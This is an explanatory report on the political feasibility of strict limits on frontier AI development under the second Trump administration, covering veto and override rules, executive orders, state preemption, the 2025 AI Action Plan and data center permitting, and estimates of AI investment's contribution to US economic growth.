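# Political feasibility of strict limits on AI development under the second Trump administration

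## What strict limits are, and who could impose or block them

A strict limit on AI development is a binding rule that stops, caps or requires government permission for the training or release of the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Supporters fear that companies will build systems they cannot control, or that criminals and hostile states will use as weapons, before anyone knows how to make them safe. Opponents expect the limits to slow US economic growth and cause the country to lose its lead over China.

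The second Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has opposed strict limits. It treats the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI models, as a main source of economic growth and of advantage over China, and it has refused calls to slow down. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but as Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Trump can still veto their bills until January 2029.

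### Political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a measure and keeps it in force, given who can block it. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from something close to this, that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. But "could" also covers things people will almost certainly never do. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but very unlikely. Estlund counts an act as feasible if the person would tend to succeed on trying and not giving up. By that test, a law requiring licenses for frontier models is feasible for Donald Trump once Congress sends him one, since he would only have to sign it.

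Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that Estlund's test works for deciding whom to blame but not for deciding what to attempt. Someone choosing between campaigns needs to know how likely each one is to succeed, which depends partly on whether the people whose cooperation it requires will try. Forecasting what can pass before 2029 serves the second purpose, so the president's unwillingness counts as an obstacle like any other, though it can also be a fair ground for criticizing him.

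Feasibility in this sense is separate from whether a measure is wise or would work technically. A bill capping chip numbers could fail for lack of votes even if inspectors could easily verify the cap, and every company might sign a voluntary pledge that changes nothing. Carey warns forecasters that too much pessimism steers people toward lesser goals, which can close off better ones later. Some obstacles are also easier to change than others. The two-thirds rule for overriding a veto is in the Constitution and will not change in two years. A majority of senators can change the Senate's 60-vote rule, and a president's opinion can change within a day.

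### The proposals, from lightest to strictest

| Proposal | What it would oblige a company to do | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Publish its safety plans and test results, and report serious accidents or misuse to a government office by a deadline. | Congress or a state |
| Outside audits | Let independent inspectors check whether it follows its safety plan and whether its test results hold up. | Congress or a state |
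| Voluntary pre-release review | Nothing by law. A company that agrees gives government testers access to a model before release. | The president, with the company's consent |
| Liability | Pay damages for harm that its models cause. It may still train and release what it likes, at its own financial risk. | Congress, a state, or courts applying existing law |
| Licensing | Get government approval before training or releasing a model, and hold the model back if the answer is no. | Congress; a state, within its borders |
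| Data center moratorium | Build no new data centers, or none above a set size, for a fixed or open-ended period. | Congress, a state, a county or a city |
| Compute cap | Keep each training run under a legal ceiling on the amount of calculation, or keep the number of AI chips in one place under a ceiling. | Congress; a state, within its borders |
| Halt to frontier training | Start no training run meant to surpass existing models, and stop any under way. | Congress; a state, within its borders |
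| International agreement | Obey whatever limits the United States and other governments have jointly accepted, and probably admit inspectors. | The president with two-thirds of the senators present, or Congress by statute, plus the foreign governments |

This order is rough, because heavy liability could deter a company more than a license that officials grant freely, and an international agreement is only as strict as its text. Licensing, compute caps and a halt to training are strict development limits under the definition above, as is any agreement that includes one of them. A data center moratorium is a borderline case because it restricts whoever is building data centers but lets developers keep training in the ones they already have.

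Whether a bill strictly limits AI development can depend on small points of drafting. An audit law that only requires a company to publish the auditor's findings is a transparency law, but if it also forbids release until the auditor approves, it becomes licensing with a private inspector. Similarly, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, can review a model for weeks before release without limiting anything if the company may release it regardless. Opponents can therefore often remove a bill's limits by changing a few words.

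"Moratorium" is also ambiguous. Politicians have used it for a ban on training AI, a ban on building data centers, and a ban on new state AI laws. The last of these would loosen the rules on AI companies.

### Why every proposal runs into data centers

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, over and over, until the model's output improves. Specialized chips do the arithmetic, and because they must constantly exchange results, developers pack them into one site or a few closely linked ones. The total amount of calculation in a training run is approximately

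chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Over 90 days it performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use.

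If Congress capped training runs at 10^26 operations, this company would have to stop on the 29th day. If there were no cap but the local utility could deliver only half the power, the company would run half its chips and need 180 days to train the same model. Limits on buildings or electricity therefore slow training, while a cap on training removes part of the reason to construct the buildings. As a result, builders, chip makers and utilities have a stake in rules that don't mention them, and a county zoning board has some influence over frontier AI even though it has no authority over software.

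Limiting data centers or compute is an imperfect way to limit AI development. Data centers also run finished models for customers, so demand for them would survive a halt to training, and a construction ban would restrict ordinary services as well as research. A developer facing a ban can rent existing space or build abroad. Better methods also get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute cap grows weaker every year.

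### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

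Judges still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against Congress's will. Under this test, a president can tell federal agencies what AI to test, buy and study, and can invite companies to submit models for review. A president would need a statute to require private companies to hold a license before training a model.

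Some existing statutes might be interpreted to allow strict limits on AI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president give defense contracts priority and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. But the act allows control over the general civilian market only for materials that the president finds scarce and essential to defense, and only when defense needs cannot be met in any other way. A president who wanted to ration AI chips could argue that they meet this test, but would have to defend that argument in court. The act is better suited to speeding up construction than to slowing it down.

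Executive orders are also easy to undo, so a limit imposed by one may not stay in force. Any later president can revoke an order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Congress can pass a law canceling an order that rests on delegated power, but the president can veto that law.

### What Congress needs

A federal statute needs a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. But ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but Mesa notes that they can now simply object. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the incoming Democratic majority of 56 will still need Republican help on most legislation.

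The Senate can get around the 60-vote rule in two ways. The first is budget reconciliation, which lets bills on taxes and spending pass with a simple majority but strictly limits what they can contain. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a licensing system almost certainly would not. The second is the "nuclear option", in which 51 senators set a new precedent that lowers the threshold. The president could still veto a bill passed either way.

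After a veto, a bill becomes law only if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber pass it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015) explains that the chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the bill dies without a vote in the other chamber. Neither chamber has to hold a vote. If every member votes, an override needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators.

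By March 2023, presidents had issued 2,585 vetoes and Congress had overridden 112 of them, or 4% (Ballotpedia, 2023). This rate slightly understates Congress's ability to override vetoes, because the total includes pocket vetoes, in which the president lets a bill lapse after Congress has adjourned and can no longer respond.

A more telling test came in January 2026, when the House failed to override Trump's first two vetoes of the term. One bill would have funded a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other would have given the Miccosukee Tribe more control over part of the Everglades. Both had passed the House and Senate unanimously, according to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. The override votes were 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, which were 36 and 47 votes short of two-thirds. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026)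 reported that many House Republicans switched sides despite pleas from their colleagues. These were small local bills, and members might weigh a vote on AI differently. Still, a lopsided vote for an AI bill is weak evidence that the same members would vote for it again after Trump vetoed it.

### Veto players

Political scientists call an actor whose agreement is necessary to change policy a veto player. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts three in American lawmaking: the House, the Senate and the president. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A president who wants the same policy as Congress adds no further obstacle.

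On a hypothetical scale, 0 is no rules on AI, 10 is a complete halt to frontier training, and current policy is at 1. The House, the Senate and the president will each accept any new policy that is closer to their own ideal than the current one. If the House's ideal is 5, it will accept anything between 1 and 9. If the Senate's is 4, it will accept anything between 1 and 7. If the president's is 1.5, he will accept nothing above 2, so 2 is the upper limit of what all three will accept, even though the House and Senate would prefer stricter rules.

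Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the outcome depends on the 290th most willing representative and the 67th most willing senator instead of the president. If the more reluctant of those two has an ideal of 2, the ceiling rises to 3. If that member is content with current policy, Congress cannot pass stricter limits over a veto.

If the president opposes a bill, enacting it takes 290 votes in the House instead of 218. In the Senate it takes 67 instead of 60, or instead of 51 if Democrats first abolish the filibuster. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that abolition may not matter until 2029, because any bill with the 67 votes to override a veto already has the 60 to end a filibuster.

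Tsebelis expected that presidents would seldom veto a bill with enough bipartisan support to pass the Senate, and that Congress could probably override a veto if one came. The votes of January 2026 contradicted this. His point that Congress has an advantage because it writes the bill holds up better. The president can only accept or reject the bill, so a skilled majority can send him the strictest version he will still sign. The Congressional Research Service observes that, in practice, Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position before a bill reaches his desk because overrides are rare.

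There are also veto players outside Congress. Any company can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, and a government can block an international agreement if the other governments insist on its signature.

### The states

States can legislate without permission from Washington under their police powers, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and the president cannot veto their bills. A state can require safety reports, make developers liable for harm or stop the construction of data centers. States have less power than Congress to restrict AI development, because a company can train its models elsewhere and the Constitution bars states from placing undue burdens on interstate commerce.

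The main threat to state laws is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by barring states from regulating a subject, or by passing a law that conflicts with their rules. Preemption requires a statute or a regulation based on one. A preemption bill faces the same 60-vote filibuster threshold in the Senate as a licensing bill, which makes it harder for Congress to override state AI laws.

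A president cannot cancel state laws just by issuing an order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international judgment, because neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the president that power. Threats to cut off federal money face a similar limit. In his first term, Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and a federal appeals court ruled that he could not impose that condition without authority from Congress. He can still send government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, and agencies can attach conditions to grants where a statute lets them.

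## January to July 2025: federal policy turns from oversight to construction

When Trump returned to office, the main federal rule on training frontier models required developers to report it. Joe Biden had created this requirement in an October 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023). Trump revoked the order on his first day, and by the end of July 2025 he had directed federal agencies to speed up the construction of data centers.

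### Biden's reporting duty

Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model above a set size. The company had to describe its training plans, name the holder of the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The tests covered whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

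Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. The company in the earlier example would have had to report both its model and its cluster. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the training threshold was a thousand times lower. A hundred of that company's chips could do that much training in about a month, so a start-up or a well-funded university lab might have had to report too.

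The reporting requirement did not strictly limit development, because a company that filed its reports could train and release what it liked. But an agency enforcing a compute cap would need to know who was training large models, where, and with how much computing power, and the reports would have supplied most of that. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training" of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Opponents therefore had some reason to see the reports as a first step toward stricter rules.

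Biden imposed the reporting duty by executive order under the Defense Production Act, so his successor could drop it without asking Congress. Commerce tried to make the duty more durable by proposing a standing regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using amounts of computation to decide who must report. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

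### Revocation and replacement

Trump's revocation of January 20, 2025, also covered many other Biden orders. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) justifies all the revocations on the general ground that Biden had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, where the law allowed, any of it that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies that could not finish this quickly were to grant exemptions in the meantime.

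Under this standard, an agency could drop a safety measure merely because it might be an obstacle to dominance, which the order does not define. The agency did not have to find the measure useless or unlawful. Almost any rule that slowed American developers would fail this test, however well it worked.

Trump later revived some of the canceled work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that his June 2026 order contains tasks similar to those in Biden's, though the newer order relies on voluntary review and does not require licensing.

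### Stargate and the Paris speech

On January 21, the day after the revocation, Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the first equity investors as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

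These were statements of intent, and the job estimates given that day differed. Fortune (2025) reported Trump's figure as 100,000, while the companies promised "hundreds of thousands". Two days before he signed an AI policy, Trump also publicly committed to issuing executive orders to make sure the new data centers had enough energy.

Vice President JD Vance took the same position abroad. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He promised that companies would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States and warned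 foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He wanted international rules that fostered AI instead of strangling it, a position that is hard to reconcile with a joint limit on training.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. A licensing requirement for frontier models would be this kind of regulation.

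### The Action Plan and the permitting order

On July 23, 2025, the White House released the plan Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three of his advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency), and Marco Rubio (national security). The plan recommended that agencies look for regulations that held back AI and revise or repeal them. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation", including investigations based on broad theories of liability. The deregulation therefore covered some milder restraints on AI companies as well as strict ones.

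*America's AI Action Plan* uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" for infrastructure. The plan has no legal force of its own, but on the day it was released Trump directed federal agencies to carry out much of its construction program, in the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, a size that the 140-megawatt site in the earlier example would exceed. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

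- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts, so every project that meets the definition qualifies automatically. The other conditions matter mostly for the things data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories. The order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar. The order sets no upper limit on size, so the largest training sites, which a compute cap would affect first, get the same help as other qualifying sites.

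Much of that help consists of shorter environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as granting a permit, before taking them. An agency can skip the full study if the action belongs to a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. Trump gave agencies 10 days to identify existing exclusions that could cover these projects, and told them to work on new ones.

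He also told Commerce to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal money can trigger a NEPA review if it gives an agency substantial control over the project. Under the order, agencies are to presume that funding for less than half of a project's cost does not give them that control. A $900 million federal loan toward a $2 billion data center would fall under this presumption, although the developer might still face a review because of a permit.

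The order changes several other steps as well:

| Step | What Trump told agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Endangered species | Consult once on the common construction work of the next 10 years, instead of starting afresh for each project. |
| Wetlands and waterways | Decide within 180 days whether these projects need a nationwide permit of their own, which could replace many individual permits. |
| Air, water, toxic waste and chemicals | Write or change Environmental Protection Agency regulations to speed up permits, and find polluted sites that developers could reuse. |
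| Federal timetable | Publish project schedules online and move eligible projects into FAST-41, an existing process for coordinating large federal permits. |
| Federal land | Offer sites held by the Interior and Energy departments, and lease suitable land on military bases by competition. |

The Energy Department had already asked companies in April how they might develop AI infrastructure on its land, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Biden had also supported construction, and the order that Trump's permitting order revoked, which Biden signed six days before leaving office, offered federal sites for AI data centers.

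Trump's order speeds up only the federal steps. He cannot use it to waive a county's zoning rules, and agencies must carry it out within existing statutes and with money Congress has appropriated.

### How construction policy works against strict limits

Nothing in these documents stops Congress from passing a strict limit. What they change is who would object, and how strongly.

The Commerce Department is the clearest example inside the government of the shift from oversight to construction. Under Biden's order, it was responsible for collecting reports on large training runs, and it contains CAISI, the most obvious body to run a licensing system. Since July 2025, the department has also had to organize financial support for data centers, and its secretary can designate projects for faster permits. If its officials proposed a ceiling on the number of chips in one place, they would be restricting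 projects they were helping to finance. The White House budget office also has instructions to work with every agency to remove rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.

Outside the federal government, each new data center gives more people a reason to oppose a cap. A county may plan its school budget around the center's taxes, and a utility may borrow to build a gas plant to power it. Both can lobby the senators whose votes a bill would need. Their interest will also outlast the executive orders, since a new president cannot repay everyone who has invested in a half-finished site. But neighbors who dislike the site gain a reason to support limits.

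The plan also gives states a financial reason not to regulate. It tells federal agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, but it does not define which laws qualify. A state that required licenses for frontier models would clearly risk losing funding, while legislators considering milder rules would have to guess whether they faced the same risk.

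Agencies can carry out the threat to withhold money only in ways "consistent with applicable law", and the ruling on sanctuary cities suggests that judges would check whether Congress had authorized it. The threat was the start of a longer campaign against state AI laws.

### The safety measures that remained

Trump's advisers acknowledged in the plan that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with the developers, and to examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior. They also asked agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, share information about threats to AI systems, and prepare for failures of those systems.

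In the AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio devoted a section to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They conceded that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They recommended that the Pentagon's research agency lead a program on interpretability, ways to control AI systems, and ways to make them resist deliberate attack, arguing that the military cannot easily rely on systems whose behavior it cannot predict.

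The plan is stricter on biosecurity than the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Companies that make DNA on request can check orders for dangerous sequences, and Biden had told agencies that fund life-science research to make recipients buy from suppliers that followed a screening framework. Suppliers could prove that they followed it by attesting to it themselves. The plan recommends extending the requirement to every institution with federal research funding, checking customers as well as sequences, and replacing voluntary attestation with enforcement.

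These measures would give the government more information and better defenses, but none would let an official stop or delay a training run or a model release. CAISI relies on developers to voluntarily share test results that Biden's order had required them to report. The enforceable requirement applies to institutions that take federal research money, and it restricts where they get DNA but not which models they train. The usual justification for the measures is national security or the government's own need for reliable AI.

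Advocates had already begun to argue in those terms. In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, describing it as a source of accurate information about biological and cyber threats and a body that could evaluate foreign models. The administration renamed the institute CAISI in June and kept both functions. This fits the rest of the plan, in which safety work survived when it served national security and left developers free to proceed, though it does not prove that the comment had any influence.

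The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's evaluations and interpretability research, and said that giving the government the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against these risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan went some way toward providing the personnel and expertise, but it did not propose any new authority over developers.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

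The administration's central argument is that the United States is in an AI race. According to the White House plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The plan says the country leads in models, chips and data center construction, but that its energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. If electricity is what limits AI growth, slow permitting weakens the US position in the race. Trump's advisers also compare AI to an industrial revolution and expect it to produce new drugs, materials and manufacturing methods, which delay would postpone.

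In Paris, Vance also said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already dominated the market, and he asked whether their safety rules would benefit the public or themselves. He cited Europe's data protection law, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal costs.

Vance's objection is a good reason to read companies' proposals closely, and it is strongest against rules that cost a small firm as much as a large one. It is much weaker against Biden's main reporting threshold. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would need to run about 8,000 of the chips in the earlier example for a full year, and few start-ups have that many. The objection is stronger against the lower threshold for biological models.

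Critics thought the plan sacrificed too much for speed. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan called it a troubling shift from safe, accountable AI toward rapid deployment by private companies. Supporters could point to the evaluations and to the caveat in Vance's speech that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", which *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes with approval. These points answer the charge that the administration ignored safety, but not the one about accountability, since a developer could receive a bad result from CAISI and release the model anyway.

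Korpan also objected that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it to carry out much of the plan. That criticism is harder to dismiss because it accepts the administration's goals. The foundation was supposed to help with the interpretability program, so cutting the foundation would weaken one of the few surviving safety measures.

Another dispute was over state AI rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* found that many of the plan's provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, but warned that withholding money from states with "onerous" rules could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. The only part of the plan that addressed this concern was a promise to respect prudent state laws.

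The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) reported fears that widespread use of AI would disrupt the job market. Vance had said in Paris that AI would make people more productive and never replace them. The plan is more cautious and offers money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, alongside training for the electricians and technicians who would build and maintain data centers.

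The race with China is a strong argument against halting training, because the United States would lose some of its lead unless China stopped too. It applies much less to a requirement to report training runs, which gives developers some paperwork and slows them very little. Trump's advisers nevertheless defended revoking Biden's order on the ground that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They objected to the regulation that reporting might lead to, and by that reasoning even a modest transparency law could meet resistance if its supporters described it as a first step.

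## How AI investment came to carry US economic growth, 2025 to 2026

Trump defends light regulation of AI by citing economic growth as well as the race with China. In a November 2025 post quoted by Gizmodo, he warned that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". A binding limit on training would threaten AI investment more directly than most state laws, so his argument depends on how much growth that investment provides.

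AI investment probably provided about a third of US economic growth in the year to mid-2026. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from almost nothing to 92%, largely because only some economists subtract imported equipment.

### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. All four now expect to spend more in 2026 than they did in January:

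| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July one, but the company blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers.

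Analysts expect the four companies and Oracle to spend $1.13 trillion in 2027, more than double their September 2025 forecast for that year, according to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo. The paper puts AI spending at an average of 1.9% of GDP a year from 2022 to 2029, partly based on forecasts, compared with 2.3% for railroads from 1865 to 1890 and 1.1% for telecom networks from 1996 to 2003. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reported that after the November elections analysts still expected robust AI spending in 2027.

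Company totals are a poor guide to what AI adds to the US economy. They include spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026). The totals also miss some AI investment, because companies increasingly lease data centers that someone else paid to build.

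Construction is the part of AI investment that most clearly takes place in the United States. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) found that construction spending was still growing only for data centers and power generation. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that as much as three-quarters of the investment in an AI data center pays for computing components, most of them from overseas.

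### From spending to growth

GDP measures what a country produces within its borders. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department office that calculates it, adds up spending by consumers, businesses, government and foreign buyers, then subtracts imports. If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million and so do imports, and the purchase adds nothing to GDP. The contribution of AI investment to growth is therefore approximately

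(change in AI investment − change in AI imports) ÷ previous period's GDP.

The last quarter of 2025 shows how much the subtraction matters. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Fed economists' estimates in percentage points of annual growth: 0.75 from AI investment, minus 0.61 for net imports of computers and parts. The US economy was then producing about $31 trillion a year, so in dollars the calculation is roughly this:

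- AI investment, at an annual rate, rose by $58 billion from the previous quarter.
- Net imports of AI equipment rose by $47 billion.
- The difference is $11 billion, or 0.035% of $31 trillion. Growth at that pace for four quarters comes to 0.14 percentage points.

An economist who left out imports would have reported a contribution five times as large.

Soto and colleagues at the Fed had to estimate the import figure because BEA's tables do not separate the imported computers that businesses buy from those that households buy. They assumed that the business share of computer imports was the same as for other imported goods. If the country imported $120 billion of business equipment and $80 billion of consumer goods, they would assign 60% of computer imports to investment. During a data center boom, the real share is probably higher, so they probably subtract too little. They also count all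 investment in power facilities, including some that serves factories unconnected with AI. Both choices tend to overstate AI's contribution.

Growth depends on the change in spending, so AI investment can stay at a record level and add nothing to growth. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, and Fitzgerald's total for the year leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. If they keep to those plans, their direct contribution to fourth-quarter growth could be close to zero. A law that froze their spending at its current level would have the same effect.

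### Why the estimates range from zero to 92%

The 92% figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 how much investment in information processing equipment and software had contributed to growth in the first half of that year. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that by the same calculation, the economy excluding those categories grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

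Furman's arithmetic fairly describes where spending rose, but it does not isolate AI's effect on GDP. His figure for total growth subtracts imports, but his figure for technology investment does not. His categories are also broad. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, points out that information processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Later writers dropped the distinction between these categories and AI. In a Richmond Fed article, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) attributed the 92% to "AI investments".

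AI's share of growth is also unstable when growth is low, so quoting the share from a weak quarter can exaggerate AI's importance. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports revised figures showing that the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The Fed economists' estimate of AI's contribution, 0.14 points, would be 70% of that. For the next quarter they estimated a contribution five times as large, 0.73 points, but the economy grew 2.1%, so AI's share fell to 35%.

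| Period | Estimate by | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% of growth | not estimated |
| All of 2025 | Joseph Politano | not given | 0.2 of 2.2 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | about 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
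| Latest three quarters, as of November 2026 | Torsten Slok | 65% of growth | not estimated |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Menzie Chinn | about equal to imports | about zero |

AI's contribution to growth looks small for 2025 as a whole. Gizmodo reports that Goldman Sachs put it at "basically zero". Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters. BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows that information processing equipment added only 0.37 points in 2025, even before subtracting imports, up from 0.09 in 2024.

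The contribution grew in 2026, though economists disagree about how much. Slok, Apollo's chief economist, calculated the 65% figure in *The Daily Spark* (2026) but said the true boost was probably smaller because he had not subtracted imports. Knightley subtracted them and got 36%, which he rounded down to about a third because some of the software and computers had nothing to do with AI. Even a third may be a little high. He adjusted imports for inflation using an index of electronic component prices, which had surged, and this reduced the measured growth in imports that he subtracted.

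The third quarter shows why a single headline can mislead. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized growth at 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown credited AI spending with part of the upward revision. But BEA also revised imports up. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which would raise AI's net contribution somewhat.

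Timing causes some of these swings. Chips that arrive in September and go into a data center in October count as AI imports in one quarter and AI investment in the next. Full-year figures are therefore more reliable than quarterly ones, which is a reason to prefer Knightley's estimate of one-third to Chinn's zero or the Fed economists' 0.73 points.

### Household wealth

AI also raises consumer spending by making shareholders richer. Knightley estimates that household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which gives about $500 billion of extra spending over the period, an average of $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP.

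This number is rough, partly because nobody can directly observe how much of a family's spending comes from its share gains. Knightley credits AI with the entire rise in financial assets, which overstates AI's contribution. But economists usually treat the 1.5 cents as extra spending every year for as long as the wealth lasts, which would make the effect more than three times as large.

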